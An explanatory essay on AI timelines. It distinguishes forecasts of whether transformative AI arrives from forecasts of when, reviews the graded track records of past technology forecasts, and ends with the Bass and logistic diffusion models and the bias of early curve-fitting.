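# Whether and When in Forecasts of Transformative AI

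## What is the difference between forecasting whether and forecasting when?

"AGI by 2035" is a typical forecast about artificial intelligence. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, though writers set the threshold differently. Such forecasts come from surveys of researchers, prediction markets, models that extrapolate the growth of computing power, and individual commentators. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the central estimates from the markets and the computing-power models now fall in the 2030s. Five years earlier, experts tended to name the middle of the century.

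A forecast that AGI will exist by the end of 2035 combines the judgment that AGI will exist at some point with the judgment that it will exist by that date. Someone can be nearly sure that AGI is coming but have very little idea in which decade. People often say that technology forecasters get the direction right and the date wrong, but nobody can test that claim on a forecast that combines the two judgments.

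"Direction" in that verdict means only that a trend is moving one way and not the other, which is a weaker claim than either judgment. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared the expectations of US adults with those of staff at the AI company Anthropic. Both groups expect AI capabilities to advance rapidly, but 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expect that AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, think that by then AI could handle at least four fifths of what they now do in their jobs. People who agree about the direction can therefore disagree widely about what AI will be able to do by a given date. A trend can also rise for decades and then flatten out before it reaches the level needed for the event that people had in mind.

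### The formula

Three quantities do the work from here on. The whether forecast, written p, is the probability that the event happens at all. The when forecast is a probability distribution over dates, given that the event happens; G(t) is the share of that distribution that falls by date t. The by-date probability, F(t), is the probability that the event has happened by date t. They fit together like this:

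F(t) = p × G(t)

By the ordinary rule for conditional probability, the chance F(t) that AGI has arrived by year t is p × G(t), where p is the chance that it ever arrives and G(t) is the chance that it arrives by t, given that it ever does. The chance that AGI has arrived by 2035, for example, is p × G(2035). As t moves into the future, G(t) climbs towards 1, so F(t) climbs towards p and never exceeds it.

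Suppose Forecaster A gives a 30% chance that the event happens before 2050, an 81% chance that it happens before 2100, and a 90% chance that it ever happens. Forecaster B gives a 30% chance that it happens before 2050 and no chance that it happens later.

| | Ever (p) | Share before 2050 | Probability by 2050 | Share before 2100 | Probability by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 90% | one third | 30% | nine tenths | 81% |
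| Forecaster B | 30% | all | 30% | all | 30% |

A and B both give a 30% probability that the event happens by 2050, but they disagree strongly. A thinks it is very likely to happen eventually but will probably take a long time, while B thinks it will come fairly soon or never. Their forecasts for 2100 would show the difference. The same 30% is consistent with any probability p from 30% to 100% that the event ever happens, as long as the probability that it happens by 2050, given that it happens at all, is 0.3/p. A single by-date probability F(t) therefore shows only that p is at least F(t).

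A bet on whether an event will "ever" happen can't be settled until the event happens, because it might always come next year. A forecaster who wants a checkable whether forecast can replace "ever" with a far horizon, a distant fixed date such as 2100. With that date, A's whether forecast is 81% and B's is 30%. One small drawback is that the nine percentage points A places after 2100 now count as a "no".

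### Means and medians that do not exist

In conversation, people usually give a number rather than a curve, as in "I have a two-year timeline". Koby Lewis considers what that number measures in the LessWrong post *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* Lewis points out that the mean, a natural guess, breaks down if there is any chance that AGI never arrives, for instance because an unrelated catastrophe comes first or governments enforce an indefinite ban. The mean is the average of all possible dates weighted by their probabilities. If we assign the "never" cases a date of infinity, even a 1% chance of "never" makes the average infinite. If we give them no date, we cannot take an average over all cases. A mean date therefore requires p, the probability that AGI ever arrives, to equal 1.

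The conditional mean, the average arrival date over only those cases in which AGI does arrive, can still be calculated. It depends only on the when forecast, and it is sensitive to the dates assigned to very late arrivals. Suppose that Forecaster A spreads probability evenly over the years to 2050, and evenly again from 2050 to 2100, with a tenth of the when forecast left for dates after 2100. If those late dates average 2150, A's conditional mean is about 2070. If they average 2500, it is about 2105, even though A's forecast for this century is the same.

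Lewis guesses that most people mean the median, the date by which AGI becomes more likely than not to have arrived, and notes that the forecasting site Metaculus and the main surveys of AI researchers use it. The median is more robust, but it doesn't always exist. It is the date at which F(t) reaches one half, and F(t) never rises above p, so anyone whose whether forecast is under one half, such as Forecaster B, has no median date. If B names a year anyway, it will be the median of the when forecast, and listeners will take it to mean that the event is more likely than not by then, which B denies. Other percentiles have the same problem. For example, only people whose whether forecast is at least 90% can name a year by which the event has a 90% chance of happening. This is one reason for surveys to ask about whether and when separately.

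Even where the median exists, it can refer to either of two dates. On the even spread above, A's when forecast reaches its halfway point around 2065, but A's by-date probability does not reach 50% until about 2070. The gap widens as p falls towards one half.

One reader answered Lewis that they mean the mode, the single most likely date, which tends to be earlier than the median. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, has published his full distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to the philosopher Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, the distribution peaks in 2028, its median is 2030, and its middle 80% runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Both 2028 and 2030 are fair summaries of Kokotajlo's forecast, even though he gave only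 a 27% chance that such AI would exist by 2028.

Forecasters also attach conditions, which change what their numbers mean. Kokotajlo's forecast has moved earlier since Ord wrote. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), he, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive during 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Their milestone is roughly the point at which a company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, assuming no nuclear war or similar catastrophe and no international pause on AI research. These conditions exclude some of the main ways AGI could arrive much later or never, so the figures are higher than the unconditional probabilities would be. Suppose there were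 a 20% chance of a pause or a catastrophe that pushed AGI past 2034. Alexander's 50% would then be 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The 20% is only for illustration, but he does not regard a pause as remote. He gives about a 40% chance to a well-designed agreement between the US and China at some time before AI becomes impossible to stop.

### Which event the date belongs to

This arithmetic means little until it is clear which event a forecast refers to. Four terms that recur in the forecasts name different events.

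Transformative AI is defined by its effect. Holden Karnofsky, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, introduced the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) for AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He meant it to be broader than AGI, so a system that sped up science on that scale would count even if it lacked many human abilities. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, found that most newcomers pictured something much smaller. To correct them, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment over recorded history. The change after the industrial revolution is far larger on these measures than the changes from the Black Death and both world wars.

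AGI, by contrast, is a term for an ability, and authors define that ability differently. Alexander defines it as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, another LessWrong post, requires AGI to replace people cost-effectively at more than 95% of economic activity, including any jobs created later. This second definition includes plumbing and nursing, which Alexander's does not, so one person could consistently expect the two kinds of AGI to arrive many years apart.

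The remaining terms come from a series of surveys by the research project AI Impacts. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, and AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers in a 2024 round. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines working without human help can do every task to a higher standard and at a lower cost than people can. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions came with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

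The pooled answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2116. Yet machines that can do every task can seemingly do every job, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI, or very soon after. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ so much. They note that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that people answering about FAOL had first considered particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver. They also suspect that some respondents read FAOL as a question about adoption, despite its wording. This is plausible, since *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also describes FAOL as a milestone that requires economic deployment as well as capability. Part of the 69-year gap may therefore come from respondents who were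 forecasting adoption rather than capability.

People attach dates to three different events: a capability exists, a company sells it, and people use it widely. These events can be years apart, because a laboratory may not release a system it has, and customers may be slow to adopt one they can buy. Each event requires the one before it, so for any given date, the probability that the capability exists must be at least as high as the probability that it is on sale, which must be at least as high as the probability that it is widely used. The same order applies to forecasts of whether each event will ever happen. Someone might give 95% to a capability eventually existing but much less to its ever becoming common, for example because of regulation. Grace and colleagues asked about an even earlier event, feasibility, for 39 tasks. They counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced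 labs could build a system for it within a year, whether or not any lab chose to.

Alexander is unusual in estimating how long the later stage will take. He defines a "diffusion gap" between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. The gap includes release, regulation, spread through the economy and adapting systems to particular jobs. He gives a 25% chance that it lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. He also gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2034. For AI to be doing half of knowledge work by 2034, AGI has to arrive by then and the gap has to be well under ten years. If the two are independent, the probability is under 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. (They may not be independent, since whatever brings AGI early might also speed its spread.) Two people who both hold exactly Alexander's views could therefore disagree about whether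 "AI does office work by 2034" is likely, because one takes it to mean that AI could do the work and the other that it actually does.

The definition of transformative AI refers to an effect, but forecasts of it often refer to a capability. Karnofsky gave at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years of 2016. Muehlhauser explains that this figure is for its development by 2036, and that its full impact need not have been felt by then. This forecast is coherent but hard to check at the time, because it may become clear that a system set off a new industrial revolution only once the revolution is well under way.

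### Planning with both judgments

Ord's dates are for transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals were at odds with ours and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100 years. He argues that nearly everyone should hold a distribution about this broad, because well-informed people disagree too much to justify a narrow one and many of them hold broad distributions. A planner should act on the whole distribution. By Ord's reading, Kokotajlo's distribution put 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% later still, so a government that planned only for the likeliest term would have about a two in three chance of planning for the wrong one. Ord wants more hedging against an early arrival, when the world is least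 prepared, but he also thinks that people who work on AI risk undervalue slow projects. A book takes about five years to have an impact, and he gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of coming sooner, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. That calculation needs only the probability that transformative AI arrives within five years. Other plans depend on the whether forecast. Ord's interval implies at least a 90% chance that transformative AI comes eventually, so almost all of his uncertainty is about when. A fund held in reserve for the transition, whenever it came, would have a 90% chance of being used under Forecaster A's forecast and a 30% chance under Forecaster B's, although the two agree exactly about 2050.

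## How often have technology forecasts come true, and how often on time?

Several groups have graded old technology forecasts, and the success rates they report range from 3% to 89%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each group counted as a success. Few of them separated events that came late from events that never came, so their results need further analysis before they can inform forecasts of whether transformative AI will arrive, or when.

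### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, a founding book of futurism, with a list of 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, put the list to eight experts from industry and universities. Each of them independently chose one of five grades, which Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, sets out:

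1. "Bingo": a remarkable prediction that came true
2. "Okay": a good prediction that came true
3. "Not Yet": the event has not happened but still might
4. "Oops": wrong
5. "What?": so wrong that the judge wondered what the forecasters were thinking

Albright averaged each forecast's eight grades and counted the forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% of the forecasts met this standard. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, and the worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

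Kahn and Wiener had been far more confident than that. They said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates, and they put 25 other innovations on a "less likely" list, for which they would have accepted odds as high as five to one in favor, a probability of 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they gave each of the 100 innovations on the main list a probability above 83%. He allows that they may have meant something looser, but they look overconfident even then.

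When an event forecast for the end of 2000 hasn't happened by then, the failure doesn't show whether the event is late or will never happen. A "Not Yet" grade doesn't settle this either, because it records only that a judge could still imagine the event happening. The grade is a censored outcome, and counting it as a late arrival would assume that the forecast was wrong only about the date. For example, a generous judge could have given human hibernation a "Not Yet" in 2002 and could give it the same grade today.

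Averaging the grades adds to the problem, because it treats "Not Yet" as halfway between right and wrong. If four judges say "Bingo" and four say "Not Yet", the average is exactly 2, and the forecast counts as accurate although half the panel thinks the event hasn't happened. If seven judges say "Okay" and one says "Not Yet", the average is just over 2 and the forecast fails. The panel's overall score is still probably about right, since Andy Hines, who teaches foresight at the University of Houston, regraded the same list alone and found that 49% had clearly occurred by 2000. Hines called another 25% "close" but did not say whether he meant close in time or close in kind, so his grades don't show whether those forecasts were right but late.

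Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with about 50% or less in every other field.

### Japan's surveys of experts

The Japanese government has the longest continuous record of technology forecasts. Since 1971, about every five years, it has asked scientists and engineers when particular developments will arrive over the next thirty years. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again. Many move towards the majority, and the median answer becomes the predicted year. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba found that repeating the questionnaire narrowed the range of dates to around five years for about half of the topics, and moved the median two or three years later for about a fifth. Between rounds, the experts learned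 only their colleagues' opinions from the survey, so the narrower range is not evidence that they had become better at predicting dates.

At the end of 2009, expert panels went back over 4,320 topics from the surveys of 1971, 1977, 1982, 1987 and 1992. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that about 70% had come about at least in part. The words "in part" carry much of that figure. Panels had also assessed each survey about 20 years after it took place, and the Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所), in its *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*, gives the split:

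| Survey | Assessed in | Fully realized | Partly realized | Unrealized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of topics judged fully realized fell with every new survey, but the experts did not necessarily get worse, because the questions also changed. Later surveys asked more often how widely a technology would spread. This depends on social conditions and is hard to judge, so panels tended to answer "partly". They also had fewer easy topics, with those that experts expected fairly soon falling from 24% of the list in 1971 to under 2% in 1992.

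The panels used "partly" broadly, both for topics where some of the content had come about and for topics that had come about on one reading but not on another. The same institute's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022) covered 1,596 topics, most of them from the 1997 and 2001 surveys, and again arrived at about 70%. It also counted some topics as "partly realized" because the definition was unclear but the thing existed to some degree.

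The 2009 panels did not compare predicted years with actual years, because they often could not pin down the year in which a development had arrived. The 70% therefore measures whether things had happened by the time of the assessment, not whether they happened on time. Repeated assessment does allow a test that Albright's single grading could not. If most misses were merely late, the unrealized share should shrink as a survey ages. Yokoo found that the fully realized share grows with time, but that the remaining 30% or so does not shrink. This matches the table, whose last column averages 29% when weighted by the number of topics in each survey. At the end of 2009, when the oldest topics were nearly 40 years old, the unrealized share was still about 30%. Different panels may have applied different standards, so small changes mean little, but a large number of late arrivals should have lowered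 the share noticeably.

Some of the unrealized topics will never happen because something else took their place. The experts surveyed in 1992 expected an international ISDN network, a digital form of the telephone system, to connect almost every country by 2004. Panels marked it unrealized because an alternative technology had overtaken it. The forecast was arguably right about the direction, since computers around the world did become connected, but the event it described didn't happen and won't happen later. Panels also cited alternative technologies for about 30% of the unrealized communications topics from the 1987 and 1992 surveys. High costs were a common reason in energy and transport. Some ideas, such as electronic newspapers sent by broadcast signal, failed because few people wanted them.

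For other topics, the expected date keeps moving back. In 1977 the experts expected a practical way to prevent cancer from spreading (metastasis) by 1993. In the next three surveys, the expected date was 1999, 2002 and 2007 in one of the two fields that covered the topic, and 2003, 2005 and 2011 in the other. In the 2009 survey, experts expected a drug by 2023 and general clinical use by 2032. The date had therefore moved back 30 years, from 1993 to 2023, in the 32 years between the first and last of these surveys. A grader who looks at only one of them can't tell whether the forecast will come true late or never.

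Experts also predicted that some developments would come later than they did. In the 1997 survey, they expected the cloning of livestock from ordinary body cells in 2015. Just after they had answered, in February 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. The 18-year gap is slightly overstated, because the Japanese wording of the topic was about practical use and Dolly was a first success. The 1971 survey had come much closer, with a date of 2000 for a similar technique in laboratory animals. But in the Japanese original of the article, *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか* (2010), Yokoo advises reading the 1971 date only as a sign that about half the experts thought cloning possible in the long run. On that reading, the survey asked for a date but collected a forecast of whether cloning would become possible.

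Technologies other than cloning also arrived early. When panels reviewed each survey about 20 years later, they judged that 20 to 30% of the topics forecast for still later dates had already been at least partly realized. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the 1992 survey that arrived more than five years early, nine of them in life science or medicine, but the panels marked all 13 as only partly realized. One was artificial intelligence that imitates the thought process of the brain, which the experts had forecast for 2017. It was either eight years early or still far off, depending on how strictly one reads "imitates".

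### Forecasts graded on the date

To judge whether a forecast came true on time, graders need a predicted year and a margin of error. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, counted a forecast as successful if the gap between the predicted year and the event was no more than 30% of the forecast's length. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. According to Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, forecasts of up to ten years succeeded 38 to 39% of the time, and longer ones 14% of the time.

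Fye and colleagues then assessed separately whether forecast events happened and whether they happened on time, which hardly anyone else had done. They found that experts' forecasts most often came true eventually, while quantitative methods such as trend extrapolation most often got the date right. They also found that forecasters were as likely to place an event too late as too early.

These findings would be very useful if they held up, but most of them did not. Carie Mullins, one of the same team, repeated the exercise on long-range forecasts for Open Philanthropy. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, could verify 435 forecasts of ten years or more, from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Only 128 were about technology, and most of the others concerned population and the economy. About 35% succeeded under the same 30% rule, and technology forecasts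 did about as well as the rest, at 37%. Longer horizons made no difference: 34% of ten-year forecasts succeeded and 36% of those over 20 years. (The rule is kinder to long forecasts, since it allows three years of error on a ten-year forecast and nine on a thirty-year one.)

Mullins did not divide the failures into late events and missing ones, but the tables allow it. They break down 422 forecasts by method, after leaving out a dozen that missed by more than 23 years:

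| Method | Forecasts | Event happened | Event happened on time | On time, if it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | 58 | 33% | 17% | 53% |
| Scenarios and gaming | 128 | 50% | 31% | 63% |
| Models | 107 | 59% | 38% | 65% |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 69% | 42% | 60% |
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 67% | 49% | 73% |
| All, including two small groups | 422 | 56% | 36% | 64% |

The columns follow the formula F(t) = p × G(t) quite closely. Overall, 56% of the forecast events happened, and 64% of those happened on time, so 36% of the forecasts came true on time. The forecasts therefore did slightly worse on whether an event would happen than on when. Of the 270 failures, 186 were events that Mullins had no record of happening, and 84 were events that happened on the wrong date. Failed forecasts were thus wrong about the event more than twice as often as they were wrong only about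 the date.

The ratio deserves less weight because many of these forecasts were for quantities, such as a growth rate over a decade, and a forecast like that can be wrong but can't really come true late. The researchers also didn't check whether forecasts that something would stay the same came true in a later year. The tables don't give the same breakdown for technology alone, where lateness makes more sense.

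In the 2013 study, experts were the best at predicting whether an event would happen, but here they were the worst, and only a third of the events they forecast happened. Almost all of their forecasts came from one document, a 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, so the expert row may reflect that document more than experts in general. Half of the forecasts in the quantitative row came from a UN projection of urban and rural populations, which change slowly. So neither study is good evidence about which methods best predict whether something will happen or when. Mullins also concludes that every method beats an uninformed guess, which would succeed 21% of the time, but the statistical test could only have revealed a method that was worse than guessing, and expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time.

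The finding that date errors go both ways did carry over. Among the events that happened, the median error was zero for three of the five main methods, and the events forecast by experts came six years earlier than predicted on average. These figures leave out the 186 events that have not happened, since they have no date error yet. If some of them do happen, most will be late, which will shift the overall errors toward lateness.

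### Military technology

Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied a simpler question, whether forecast technologies came to exist. They collected 81 statements from the 1990s about which military technologies would exist by 2020, drawing on five sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as existing if someone in any advanced country had built and qualified a system, put it on sale or used it, even experimentally. They ignored whether armies had adopted it, because adoption depends on wars and politics.

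The average grade was 0.76, about twice Mullins's success rate. Technologies that arrived early received full credit, so the forecasters only had to name something that would exist within 20 to 30 years. This is a good result for long-range forecasts of whether a technology will arrive, but it is little evidence of skill at predicting when in that period it will arrive.

The authors also dropped statements too vague to assess before grading, which probably raised the score. Where a forecaster had written that a technology might be possible if research went well, they changed the statement to say that the technology would be available, which probably lowered the score. The list also includes opposite forecasts. One source predicted that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms, and two others predicted that an airborne laser would be able to destroy aircraft.

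Kott and Perconti then measured whether the forecasts got the direction of technology right. They asked whether each statement pointed to an area that had advanced significantly and still attracted research money, and 72 of the 81 (89%) did. That is 13 points higher than the same forecasts scored when judged on whether the predicted events happened. But the direction test is easy to pass. A forecast of practical fusion power could have passed it in almost any recent decade, and an active research field is weak evidence that the forecast product will ever exist.

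As in Albright's panel, scores varied a lot by subject. Forecasts about sensing, communications, command and cyber warfare averaged 0.87. Those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65, and within that group, forecasts about weapons that fire at visible targets averaged 0.50.

### Why graders disagree about futurists

Futurists score their forecasts much higher than their critics do. In an article, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited the inventor Ray Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off. Dan Luu, a programmer and blogger, checked the list of predictions the article cited and scored it at 7%.

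Dates explain little of this disagreement. Counting the 12 near misses as wrong only lowers Kurzweil's score from 86% to 78%. The other 71 points of the gap come mostly from whether the graders thought the predicted thing had happened at all. Luu's main complaint is that Kurzweil rounds up. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year, and predicted that within ten years it would be growing by more than a year every year. By Luu's figures, it was growing by 0.2 years in the US and 0.3 worldwide. Kurzweil was right that life expectancy was rising, but it wasn't growing by more than a year every year by 2011. By 2016 the predicted date had moved to 2029, so it moved back 18 years in 15 years.

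Luu graded people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists whose predictions were old enough to check. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others got no score because their predictions were too vague or too few. Karnofsky's 2022 essay, *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine*, was more favorable. It relied on grades for predictions made by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

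Part of the difference comes from how the forecasters were chosen. A list of famous futurists is likely to favor people with bold visions, and three writers are too few to represent a profession. Luu acknowledges that the comparison group has the opposite bias, because it consists of people Luu remembered as having good records. One of them, the economist Bryan Caplan, scored 100%, mostly by making conservative predictions and betting against people who had made rash ones. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were, and nobody in this dispute has a baseline, such as what well-informed people of the time would have said about the same questions.

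How graders treat vague predictions matters at least as much. Luu credits Bill Gates and other early Microsoft leaders with "uncanny accuracy" about the future of technology but gives them no score, because they were vague about when things would happen. A lenient grader would count those predictions as hits, so strict graders discard many predictions that were right about the direction but gave no date. Hines's experience suggests how much the grader's strictness matters. Hines had put the record of a group of futurist colleagues at about 67%, then graded Kahn and Wiener strictly and arrived at 49%.

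### What is left of "right direction, wrong date"

Hindsight favors the forecaster, because a grader who knows what happened will find a reading of an old forecast that fits. Mullins's researchers came across a 1964 forecast that the military would have a lightweight rocket weapon for individual soldiers by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. They assumed they had misunderstood the forecast, which was reasonable, but this kind of assumption also protects forecasters from their worst mistakes. About 41% of the forecasts in the study needed at least moderate interpretation, and only 22% needed none. Albright's judges agreed about satellite broadcasts to homes but disagreed about "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which almost anything could satisfy.

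People also remember forecasts selectively. In 2014 the press celebrated predictions that Asimov had made for that year in 1964, but Kott and Perconti know of no one who had scored them as a set. Luu observes that poor forecasters often advertise a few hits to sell their next predictions. The systematic collections avoid this by grading whole lists, but they still omit technologies that nobody forecast. Kott and Perconti consider failing to forecast a technology as serious as making a wrong forecast.

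A forecast with no end date can't be proven wrong, and neither can one whose date is pushed back each time it arrives. The Japanese surveys are the best evidence on whether missed forecasts come true later, because panels repeatedly rechecked the same lists. The panels didn't find that the misses were gradually coming true.

"Right direction, wrong date" is mostly correct about trends, but it is a weak claim and has exceptions. Luu says that the writer Alvin Toffler tended to predict that a trend would continue just as it was about to stop. For particular events, the phrase is wrong for at least half of the failed forecasts. Roughly 30% of the Japanese topics and 44% of Mullins's forecasts had not happened when someone checked, often decades later. When an event did happen, the forecast date was often reasonably close, with some events coming earlier than predicted and others later.

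The best-supported result in these collections is that forecasts about computing did better than forecasts about other technologies. Albright's panel and the Army scientists both found this, Fye and colleagues found it for computers and robots, and information technology had a high rate of full realization in Japan. Albright attributes it to steady trends, already under way in 1967, of rising computing capabilities and falling costs. This is some reason to expect forecasts about AI to do better than forecasts about energy or transport. The reason is weaker for forecasts of a threshold such as AGI than for forecasts of cheaper computing, because we can't tell from a steady trend in cost how much computing the threshold requires.

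## What do diffusion and substitution models show about timing?

Adoption is one of the few parts of technological change with long and fairly steady data, and since the 1960s researchers have used formulas to turn early adoption figures into dates. The formulas describe diffusion, the spread of a technology through its possible users after it exists. For AI, they apply to the gap that Alexander estimated between AI that could do most office work and AI that does much of it, but not to when someone first builds such an AI. They are still a good test of "right direction, wrong date" because each formula has one number for how far a technology spreads and others for how fast.

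### The ceiling problem

New technologies tend to spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new users. The logistic curve is the simplest formula with this S shape:

f(t) = m / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here f(t) is the share of possible users who have the technology at time t, m is the ceiling at which that share levels off, r is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the midpoint, when the share reaches half the ceiling and adoption is fastest. The share's proportional growth rate is r × (1 − f/m), so it starts close to r, falls to half of r at the midpoint and approaches zero near the ceiling.

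The ceiling, m, determines whether some events happen at all. Half of all households will eventually own the product if m is 80%, but they never will if m is 20%, and then there is no date to forecast. A forecaster therefore needs to know the ceiling, but the early part of the curve gives almost no information about it.

Two hypothetical technologies both start with 0.1% of their possible users and grow about 20% a year (r = 0.2). They differ only in their ceilings.

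| Year | Share with a 20% ceiling | Share with an 80% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 0.72% | 0.73% |
| 20 | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| 30 | 13.4% | 26.8% |
| 40 | 18.7% | 63.1% |

After ten years the shares differ by about 0.02 percentage points, less than the error in almost any survey of users. Growth rates are hardly more informative. At a 1% share, the first technology is growing at 19% a year and the second at just under 20%. Yet the first reaches its midpoint after 26.5 years and the second after 33.4. The gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the ceilings, divided by the growth rate, which is ln(4)/0.2, or 6.9 years. If both grew at 5% a year with the same ceilings, the midpoints would be 28 years apart.

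The difference is visible by year 20, but a real forecaster doesn't know the growth rate r either. A high ceiling with slightly slower growth produces nearly the same data as a low ceiling with slightly faster growth.

Early data predict early milestones. The two technologies reach 1% within about two months of each other, so extending the trend would date that milestone very accurately. That accuracy would not be evidence of whether or when either technology reaches 25%. The second reaches it just before year 30, and the first never does.

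### The Bass model

In marketing, the standard tool is a model that Frank Bass introduced in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). The ceiling m is now the number of people who will ever buy the product. The innovation rate p is the chance that someone buys in a given year regardless of earlier buyers, for example because of advertising. The imitation rate q measures how much that chance rises as other people buy. (This p has nothing to do with the whether forecast, which is also written p.) If N people have bought so far, the number of new buyers per year is

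(p + q × N/m) × (m − N)

The first bracket is the chance that a person who hasn't bought yet will buy this year, and the second is the number of people who haven't bought yet.

The most often cited averages are p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. With these values, people buy at a rate of 3% of the eventual market per year just after launch. Once half the market has bought, the chance has risen to 0.03 + 0.19, or 22%, but it applies only to the remaining half, so the rate is 11% of the eventual market per year. Sales rise while imitation outweighs the shrinking pool of people left, and then they fall. The peak comes at

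T = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

which is ln(12.7)/0.41, or about 6.2 years after launch. By then 46% of the eventual buyers have bought. If p is close to zero, the curve is almost exactly logistic, with q in the place of r.

The ceiling doesn't appear in the formula for T, so a forecaster who already knew p and q could date the peak without knowing how many people will ever buy. Average values from past cases are a poor substitute for knowing p and q, because they vary a lot between collections of cases. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of notes on marketing research, gives average values of p from 0.0007 to 0.03 and of q from 0.38 to 0.53. With values from these ranges, the formula puts the peak anywhere from 5 to 16.5 years after launch. The same notes give an average time to peak sales of 16 years in developed countries and 19 in developing ones, far longer than the six years of the usual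 example.

Some of this variation reflects real differences between products and places, and some comes from the researchers' methods. In *Innovation Diffusion*, a history of the field, Muller and Peres report that the same product can spread at very different rates even in countries on the same continent. In *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990) pooled 213 applications and related the models' parameters to the type of innovation and the country, but also to the exact form of the model and the estimation procedure.

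### What happens when forecasters fit the curve early

Instead of borrowing averages, forecasters can estimate m, p and q from the product's own first years of sales. Bass tested the model on eleven consumer durables and reported good predictions of the size and date of the sales peak, though the test used historical data. The textbook chapter *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model* goes further and says the first few periods of sales are enough for "a fairly good forecast", with video recorders and answering machines as examples.

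Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, give good reasons to doubt this. They fitted the Bass model to twelve innovations repeatedly, adding later years of data each time. The parameters are supposed to describe the whole life of the product, so they should have stayed roughly constant. But for each 10% rise in the number of adopters observed so far, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%, q fell by about 10% and p rose by about 15%. In many studies, the estimated ceiling was also close to the number of people who had already adopted by the last year of data. A forecaster who trusted such a fit would keep concluding that the product had nearly finished spreading.

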